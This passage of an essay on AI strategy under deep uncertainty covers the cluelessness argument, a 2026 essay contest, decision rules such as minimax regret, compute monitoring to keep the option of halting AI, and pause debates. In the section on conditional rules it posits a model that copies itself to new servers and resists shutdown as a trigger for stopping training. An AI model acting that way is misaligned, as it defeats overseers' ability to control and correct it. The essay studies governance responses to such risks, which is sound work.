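Facts could overturn only the third premise. In a 2021 paper defending the importance of the far future, Greaves and William MacAskill accepted that probabilities might be imprecise but doubted that this would change their conclusions. They didn't think a reasonable set of beliefs would include any on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as one life per $100,000.

DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire. If it could, the set would contain negative numbers as well as small positive ones. The negative numbers are hard to exclude because a reasonable person can't give zero probability to Ngo's account of how the AI safety movement backfired.

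MacAskill has also defended the idea that unknown effects cancel out. If nobody knows which way the undiscovered considerations point, he would treat them as balanced and decide based on the known ones. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing the direction is different from knowing that there is none, and that each new discovery gives some hint about what is still undiscovered, which upsets the supposed balance. Robi Rahman, commenting on the essay, called this great news because anyone who gets such hints can use them to correct their estimate. DiGiovanni answered that the hints point in several directions and their overall direction is unclear.

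He also argues that because effective altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of an intervention, they will probably find more. One reader asked him for the clearest example of people having good reason to be confident that something helped, and later having good reason to be confident that it hurt. The reader didn't think the early campaign to warn people about AI qualified, since most of those involved had never been that sure it would do good. If that is typical, people have mostly moved from one uncertain opinion to another, which is a weaker reason for doubt than repeated complete reversals would be.

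Ngo hopes that better theories of society could reduce cluelessness. People can't predict what an AI safety movement will do partly because nobody has a good general account of how movements work. When asked whether such an account would help, DiGiovanni suspected that we would still be clueless, because the bar for judging total consequences is so high. But he found the question hard, since he couldn't picture what a good enough theory would look like. Ngo's proposal at least gives researchers something to work on. A theory that correctly predicted how movements affect the technologies they worry about would remove one source of doubt, even if it didn't help anyone judge the value of a future in space.

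The conclusion is hardest to accept when applied to learning. If DiGiovanni is right, an impartial altruist has no more reason to study which interventions work than to stare at a wall. A contributor to the discussion found this very odd, because staying alive and learning things helps with almost any goal. DiGiovanni replies that learning has side effects too. A person who spends her evenings studying interventions may become excited about one that does harm, when she would otherwise have left things alone. That can happen, and Szilard's uranium is a case where ignorance was lucky. But it's a weak reason to think learning is no better than staring at a wall, unless one already accepts that one option is better than another only if it is better under every probability distribution being considered.

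### The 2026 competition

DiGiovanni's conclusion threatens most of what effective altruists do, but few of them had answered it in public. So *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) opened an essay contest with several thousand dollars in prizes, and up to $50,000 more for an entry that solved the problem or refuted the argument. Entrants had to reject a particular premise, show that the conclusion didn't follow, or accept it and explain what an altruist should do next. They submitted 76 essays, and EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the ones chosen for publication in August.

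The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that even if the premises are true, the conclusion is false. Suppose you know nothing about whether some statement X is true, so your probabilities for it run from below 1% to above 99%. You can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. Neither bet beats the certain life under every probability, so on DiGiovanni's view you have no reason to prefer either of them. But you could toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. If *p* is the probability of X, the expected number of lives saved is

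0.5 × 100*p* + 0.5 × 100(1 − *p*) = 50

whatever *p* is. The coin toss beats the certain life under every distribution, so you are justified in preferring it after all.

Thornley showed that this generalises. If an action isn't the best available under any of your distributions, some random mixture of other actions beats it under all of them. He concluded that you should avoid such actions and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. The easiest of these to find is the one your best guess recommends, so this advice is almost the same as acting on your best guess.

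One judge called the argument really neat but wasn't persuaded by the ending. Being the best choice under one distribution is very weak support for an option. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company, for example, might be best under one distribution and terrible under another that favors leaving to campaign for a pause. The coin is also strange, because once it lands, you are holding one of the two bets and have no reason to prefer it to the certain life you gave up.

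Magnus Vinding, whose essay shared second place, criticizes the maximality rule itself. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, he imagines an action that could spare a group of people a lifetime of torture. Its expected effect ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond more. Under the maximality rule, that extra nanosecond is enough to leave no reason to act.

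Vinding would let one option be better than another to a degree. If an action's expected value compared with doing nothing runs from a low of *L*, below zero, to a high of *H*, above zero, one simple measure of how far it is justified is

(*H* + *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

The measure runs from −1, fully worse than doing nothing, to +1, fully better. A range from −1 to 100 scores 99/101, or about 0.98. The bed-net donation above, with its range from −19 to +21, scores 2/40, or 0.05, which leans slightly towards giving. Vinding thinks such leanings favour research that improves our estimates and building up money and skilled people for later use.

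Two judges replied to *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. DiGiovanni said that the ends of the range are so vague that he can't tell whether the high end is further from zero than the low end. If so, the score could have either sign. Jesse Clifton pointed out a flaw in Vinding's suggestion to compare options by the middle of their ranges. Adding the same background event to both options can reverse their order without changing the difference between them. Vinding answered that this happens only where the maximality rule would give no ranking anyway, and that a rule which lets a nanosecond outweigh a lifetime has worse flaws. He seems right about the nanosecond. But few people think AI strategy is that lopsided, and in closer cases DiGiovanni's reply is hard to answer.

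The third winning essay defends bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding on the others. Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous entry, applies this one person at a time. You ask which option is better for each person, leave out everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the rest. The essay tests the method on a hard case, in which nobody has any idea how likely an event is:

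| Person | Option A, event happens | Option A, it doesn't | Option B, event happens | Option B, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Third | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

A is better for the first person whatever happens. It is better for the second person only if the event has more than a two-thirds chance, and for the third only if the event has less than a one-third chance, so the method sets both people aside and picks A, even though B is certain to produce more total welfare. *Impartial Partially* accepts this result because only the first person could object to either option on the basis of what anyone knows.

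Mogensen, the third judge, suggested naming whichever person would get 20 under B "Twiggy". A is then certain to be worse for Twiggy, so the first person is no longer the only one with a complaint. A more practical worry is that almost any large action changes who will exist. If everyone who would live in only one of the two futures counts, the enormous uncertainty about the long run returns. All three judges found merit in the essay, but Clifton and DiGiovanni doubted that the method would give much guidance in real cases.

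The judges withheld the $50,000, and their minds had not changed much. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because one judge wrote it, another had worked with him on bracketing, and the third is known for a paper with a similar conclusion. The organisers said they had tried to recruit other experts, and the judges did publish their reasons. The entries by Thornley and Vinding, and the bracketing essay, mostly accept that people know very little about the long run. They disagree about what someone in that position may do.

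### What follows if the argument succeeds

DiGiovanni's argument that nobody can tell whether AI safety work helps in the long run is not a reason to stop that work, because the long-run consequences of stopping are just as hard to judge. The argument also gives no reason to prefer a pause, a race, or leaving AI to the market over the other two. Companies therefore can't use it to oppose regulation, and neither can campaigners use it to oppose those companies.

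The maximality rule also weakens the familiar advice to look for interventions that are better than nothing under every reasonable assumption. Suppose one plan's expected value runs from +1 to +2 and another's from −5 to +10. The first is certainly better than nothing, and the second may not be. But the second could also be much better than the first, so under this rule there is still no reason to choose the first.

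DiGiovanni stresses that his conclusion applies only to impartial altruism and other values concerned with very distant consequences, so other things can still matter. A researcher can refuse to deceive the public, keep her promises and care about the people around her without having a view about the next million years.

People who reject the argument also have to say where it fails, because different answers lead to different choices about what to work on. Someone who thinks she may set aside the effects she is clueless about should probably favour causes with clear near-term benefits, such as malaria nets. Someone who trusts her best guess about everything has to include as many strange and speculative considerations as she can, even if they change her view of her favourite plan.

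## How to act when the right strategy is uncertain

A legislator who accepts every reason for doubt still has to vote on the bill in front of her. If she votes no because she can't tell whether it would help, AI companies carry on as before, and she can't tell whether that will help either. Tobacco companies spent decades stressing the uncertainty of the science while people kept smoking. Someone who demands proof that a new rule will do good, but not that a company's next model will, is using doubt to protect the status quo.

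Doubt about consequences applies to launching a model as much as to banning the launch, and sometimes it is a reason to intervene more. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tested climate policies across conflicting economic models without assigning probabilities to them. It found that a policy chosen to hold up across the models would cut emissions faster.

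But the legislator can't tell from the objection how to vote. Even "leaving things as they are" could mean either leaving the law alone while the technology changes quickly or trying to stop the technology from changing, which would take a lot of new law.

### Choosing without probabilities

Analysts in engineering and public policy call uncertainty "deep" when nobody can say how likely the possibilities are. They have developed ways of making decisions that don't require probabilities, and *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines the reasoning behind them.

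Suppose a government can pause the training of larger models, license their release, or leave developers alone and prepare society for the effects. It can imagine three worlds. Here are some invented scores out of 100:

| Policy | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | A rival ignores all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| License | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Prepare | 35 | 90 | 60 |

A policy's regret in a given world is the gap between its score and the best score any policy gets in that world. If alignment is hard, preparing scores 35 and the best policy, a pause, scores 90, so preparing has a regret of 55.

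| Policy | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | A rival ignores all limits | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| License | 30 | 20 | 20 | **30** |
| Prepare | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Under the minimax regret rule, a government would choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is licensing. Licensing isn't the best policy in any of the three worlds, but its score is never far below the best. A government that treated the worlds as equally likely and compared average scores would instead choose to prepare, which averages about 62, against 57 for licensing and 47 for a pause.

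Robust satisficing, which Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. If 40 is good enough, licensing reaches it in all three worlds, while the other policies each fall short in one. But if the government requires 80, licensing never reaches it, while a pause and preparation each do so in one world. The choice of policy therefore depends on the threshold, which the rule doesn't specify.

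Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing's "good enough" standard by comparing it to voting. Suppose 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want only the tax. If someone adds a second version of the combined policy, the 60% may split evenly between the two versions, and the tax alone wins with 40%. This doesn't happen if people can vote for every option they find acceptable. In the same way, a rule that picks whichever policy is best under the most assumptions can reject a good policy because a similar one is also available. Robust satisficing mostly avoids this problem. It also avoids a problem with the maximality rule from the last section, which lets a single extreme view block a verdict.

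Both rules depend on which worlds the government lists. Suppose a minister adds a fourth world, in which alignment is so hard that only a pause does much good, and the scores are 80 for pausing, 10 for licensing and 5 for preparing. The largest regrets become 50 for pausing, 70 for licensing and 75 for preparing, so pausing is now the best choice. If she instead removes the world where alignment is hard because she finds it far-fetched, preparing is the best choice, with no regret.

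The choice also depends on which policies are listed, including ones that nobody following the rule would choose. If we add an all-out race for superintelligence that scores 0 if alignment is hard, 80 if it is easy and 100 if a rival ignores all limits, its largest regret is 90, so it is rejected. But it raises the best score in the last of these worlds from 60 to 100. Licensing's largest regret therefore rises to 60, while preparing's stays at 55, so a government following the rule should now prepare.

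Robust satisficing has a related problem. If the bar is 60, licensing and preparing each pass in two of the original three worlds. But if "a rival ignores all limits" is split into one world where the rival is China and another where it is someone else, preparing wins because it passes in three worlds and licensing still passes in two, although the government has learned nothing new. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that counting worlds implicitly assigns probabilities, because it works much like treating every world as equally likely.

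The usual remedy is to use a computer to consider many more possible futures. Researchers at RAND compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions, and their method includes searching for cases that would overturn the resulting advice. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes how analysts can also use early results to invent new policies and revise the list of futures. But climate researchers start with equations and plausible ranges, while nobody has an accepted model of how governments and companies would behave during a transition to transformative AI. A computer also can't add possibilities that no one has thought of.

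A table like this still helps explain why people disagree. Someone who wants a pause and someone who wants licensing may agree on every score and disagree only about which worlds to include.

### Keeping the option to stop

A government that can't decide whether to restrain AI could try to keep the ability to do so later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose that ability. He works at MIRI and earlier helped write its comparison of four routes for the world. He considers whether governments could still cap the computing power used for training, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and check on one another.

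He lists 15 ways to lose this ability. He rates four as reversible, such as AI companies gaining political influence, and six as difficult to reverse, such as losing track of existing chips. He rates the other five, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the top open models fit in about a terabyte, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

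Estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability range from 3 to 60 times a year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then after two years the same job would take

100,000 / 3² ≈ 11,000 chips  
100,000 / 60² ≈ 28 chips

Inspectors could probably find 11,000 chips in one place, but 28 would fit in a cupboard.

Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require companies to report dangerous AI abilities, and start talking to rivals. He says this would cost relatively little and would not halt AI development. The AI company employees who signed July's appeal, about 1,337 according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, want something similar.

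Some of these measures would keep options open for the major governments by closing them for others. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead. New chips would have to report their location to work. Governments would allow chipmaking equipment to go only to countries likely to accept inspections. A university that wants its own chips, or a country that wants its own chip industry, would lose that choice.

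The option's value also depends on the quality of the government that holds it. Suppose the monitoring system costs 1 unit, there is a 20% chance that governments will need it, and using it would then do 10 units of good.

0.2 × 10 − 1 = +1

Now add a 10% chance that some government abuses the system to control its rivals or its critics, doing 15 units of harm.

0.2 × 10 − 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.5

Barnett also thinks that a government that lets anyone train a catastrophically dangerous model may already have lost the option to halt development. Nobody can yet tell in advance which model that will be, so he recommends acting early. Taken strictly, this reasoning would require governments to halt development now to keep the ability to halt it later. His proposals are much milder, but a cautious official could easily take the argument further than he does.

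Export controls might even destroy the option they are meant to protect. Ord notes in his Forethought essay that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years since the first controls to build up its own chip industry. Chipmaking would then be less concentrated and harder to monitor.

Tracking chips still seems one of the better bets. It costs little compared with most of the alternatives, and a pause, a treaty and a slower pace would all require it. But Barnett accepts that it is less useful for rules based on liability or companies' own reports. Someone who thinks governments should never restrain AI has little reason to fund it.

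### Stopping first

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose work on digital money influenced Bitcoin, would stop AI development now. He partly agrees with DiGiovanni that people have failed to think of many of the possibilities that matter, though he isn't sure about the whole argument. He thinks the best response is to choose the course that changes the world least, because its effects are easiest to predict. People could then work patiently through the crucial considerations and attempt a transition to advanced AI only when they seemed to have found the most important ones.

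Dai is right that a world without more powerful AI would be more familiar than a world with it. Stopping everyone from building it would make the technology more predictable, but it might make politics less predictable. Governments following Barnett's plan would monitor chips and restrict research that makes AI more capable. They might also interview researchers regularly about their work and, in extreme cases, attack a project that broke the rules. No one has tried anything like this with a technology that so many companies and armies want.

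Richard Ngo thinks a pause could be extremely good but could easily go very badly, and that almost nobody is thinking clearly about the difference. He is particularly worried about versions that would give a few people something close to a dictator's power. He has also compared AI safety with the environmental movement, which he thinks made climate change worse by opposing nuclear power, though he advises listeners to discount his claims by about a fifth. People who gave up reactors kept using electricity, much of it from coal, and a badly designed pause could similarly push AI research into secret projects that take less care.

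A pause can also come too early. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, argues that pausing would do far more good later, and that a voluntary pause now might use up the willingness to do it. Ngo is sceptical of this kind of reasoning. A short pause could give governments practice and make the next one easier. There is hardly any evidence for either view.

Dai's plan also needs some way to tell when the waiting should end. As in Bostrom's voting example, nobody knows how many considerations remain, and those who want to prolong the halt can always suggest that there may be another. Dai's argument is more convincing as a reason to avoid drastic and irreversible steps. It also helps less with the choices most people face, because an individual can only campaign for a halt, and a campaign's effects are much harder to predict than those of a halt that everyone obeys.

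### Planning for many dates

Some of the uncertainty is about when transformative AI will arrive, and for that part Ord gives more practical advice, which is to plan for the whole range of credible dates. Using Kokotajlo's published forecast, for example, he calculates a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A plan that works only if it arrives in the likeliest term would fail about two times in three.

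Ord wants governments to put extra effort into preparing for transformative AI to arrive early, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks people already working on AI safety may focus too much on early arrival and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes about that long to have much effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He had previously thought he had no time to write another one. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. Slow projects have the further disadvantage that work on AI safety is probably worth more now, while few people are doing it.

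A late arrival would also change which plans make sense. By 2035 different companies may be leading with different methods, and unemployment may have made AI the main political issue. Ord therefore advises people to be wary of plans that depend on the details of today's world, and of compromising their values to please whoever is in charge now. Campaigners should also avoid warnings that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

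This helps someone decide when a project needs to produce results, but not whether it will do good. Ord's examples, such as books and students, mostly have limited downsides. Suppose a funder backs many projects, each with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good. If each failure only wastes 1 unit of money, the average project is well worth funding. Spreading effort is much riskier when a failure does real damage.

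0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = +9.1

If each failure instead does 15 units of harm, the average project makes things worse.

0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 15 = −3.5

Ngo made a similar point in a talk to effective altruists. Betting on a few huge successes suits start-ups, since the ones that fail just close, but a bad AI law can do as much harm as a good one does good. Projects can also cancel each other out. A foundation that funds both a campaign to slow AI and a company that speeds it up may spend its money with little net effect.

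### Narrower questions

Karnofsky tried to make AI strategy more manageable by considering only one scenario at a time. In 2022 he proposed "nearcasting", which means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's.

Karnofsky's main example was an imaginary company called Magma, which has good reason to believe it can build transformative AI within about a year. It can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a less careful rival getting there first. These details let him ask which safety measures Magma should use and when it should release the system. He also hoped that repeating this exercise as the world changed would teach people something, though he didn't think it would be a good source of feedback.

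Nearcasting's advice can be no better than its assumptions. The lead it assumes for Magma now looks generous, given how much of its own lead Anthropic believes it lost by holding Mythos back, but the assumption was specific enough for people to notice that it might be wrong. Nearcasting also offers little guidance for the later dates that Ord wants people to plan for, so anyone who planned only with it would be betting that transformative AI arrives early.

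Another option is to adopt a rule now that takes effect only if a specified danger appears. For example, a law could require developers to stop training larger models once any model can copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Someone who thinks this will never happen should expect the law to do little harm, so people with opposite views about AI could support it.

The danger is hard to recognise, as Anthropic found when its own thresholds proved unclear. Barnett expects the same problem for governments, which may realise only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return.

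How much a late alarm matters depends on whether there will be a second chance. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, thinks people can fail at alignment many times and still recover, because no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky fears that there won't be enough time for this. A rule that takes effect slightly late will allow some damage before people tighten it if Leike and Garriga-Alonso are right, but it will be useless if Yudkowsky is. That is a reason to set the trigger early and accept false alarms, though the rule will lose some supporters with each one.

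### Rules of conduct

Ngo doubts that he or almost anyone else in the field can work out the large-scale effects of such plans, and would rather rely on rules about how to behave. In *What just happened?* he is especially suspicious of doing something one fears so that other people will do less of it later. He compares this to investing in a stock market bubble and planning to sell just before the crash. The investor has to outguess other people with the same plan, and his investment makes the bubble bigger.

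Ngo instead proposes that people choose as if they were deciding for many others too, because others may copy the choice or reach it independently by similar reasoning. In the earlier example, each of the three chatbot developers would then have asked what happens if all of them go ahead, and counted a speed-up of three years rather than five months or none. Ngo also wants people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, admit when those beliefs turn out to be false, and sometimes turn down money, prestige or power.

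Barnett considers justified trust between rivals, such as AI companies or the United States and China, the only aim of AI governance reliable enough to plan around. Such trust needs evidence, and he suggests that the two governments could start by telling each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their systems have become. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

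The main difficulty is that people disagree about what the rules are, so someone who wants a job at an AI company can usually find a set of principles that allows it. One of Ngo's readers thinks a five-year-old could supply most of the rules: tell the truth, don't speed up AI and don't found companies that speed it up. Another asks whether that would mean refusing to use ChatGPT. A third points out that people who value integrity disagree about whether honesty only forbids lying or also requires volunteering everything important.

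That is true, but it is harder to do if a group has agreed on its rules beforehand. As another reader replied, evidence about consequences changes constantly, so a self-serving change of mind can easily pass for an honest one. A person who drops a rule she has publicly promised to follow has more to explain.

Keeping the rules also means giving up money and status. Jan Kulveit, whose group held back ideas that could have advanced capabilities, doubts that most people can keep turning these down without starting to believe whatever would let them accept. He adds that people admired for their integrity have often taken the tempting job first. Kokotajlo is well known partly because he left OpenAI and then criticised it. Someone with even stronger principles might never have joined, and would be less well known as a result.

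DiGiovanni's more basic doubt is that an instinct for honesty may have evolved because it helped small groups cooperate, which is no evidence that it improves the distant future. But people have reasons not to deceive one another that don't depend on the distant future. The rules also have fairly predictable benefits, because rivals who keep their word find it easier to make agreements. They are less useful for deciding what to do, since the legislator could follow them by not lying about the bill and still not know how to vote on it.

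### What a humble plan would say in advance

Whichever of these approaches someone prefers, she can write down what she expects before she acts. This goes a step beyond Ngo's advice about stating one's beliefs, because it includes what will happen if they prove wrong. For a law that required a licence before the release of the most capable models, the statement might look like this:

| What to state | Invented example |
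|---|---|
| Expected effect | Within two years, inspectors find at least three serious faults that developers then fix before release (70% likely) |
| Possible side effect | A major developer moves its training abroad (10% likely) |
| Signs of failure | Inspectors approve every model without changes, or a licensed model causes a disaster that the tests should have caught |
| Condition for reversal | The law lapses after three years unless an independent review recommends keeping it |

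Outsiders could score these forecasts. Bad scores would show within two or three years that the law's supporters had misunderstood how it works, though good scores wouldn't prove that the law had made a catastrophe less likely.

Few existing rules are this specific. Kolt and colleagues found that four major AI governance frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, all allow for changes, but none specifies what information should lead to one. They don't necessarily see this as a defect, since nobody can list every circumstance in advance. A law could still name the events that require a review and let the reviewers decide how to respond.

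Private strategies need the same kind of review. *Have we already lost?* revisits a 2024 plan for AI safety and examines what has changed since. In its assessment, practical alignment work is in better shape than expected, but much else has gone worse. Such a review is more useful if people wrote down their expectations at the start, because they can easily remember having been less sure than they were.

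The condition for reversing an action is the hardest to write, and some actions can't be reversed at all. A licensing law can lapse, but no one can recall published model weights or call off a race that a new company has started. Anyone who proposes an irreversible step should say beforehand what evidence would persuade them not to take it.
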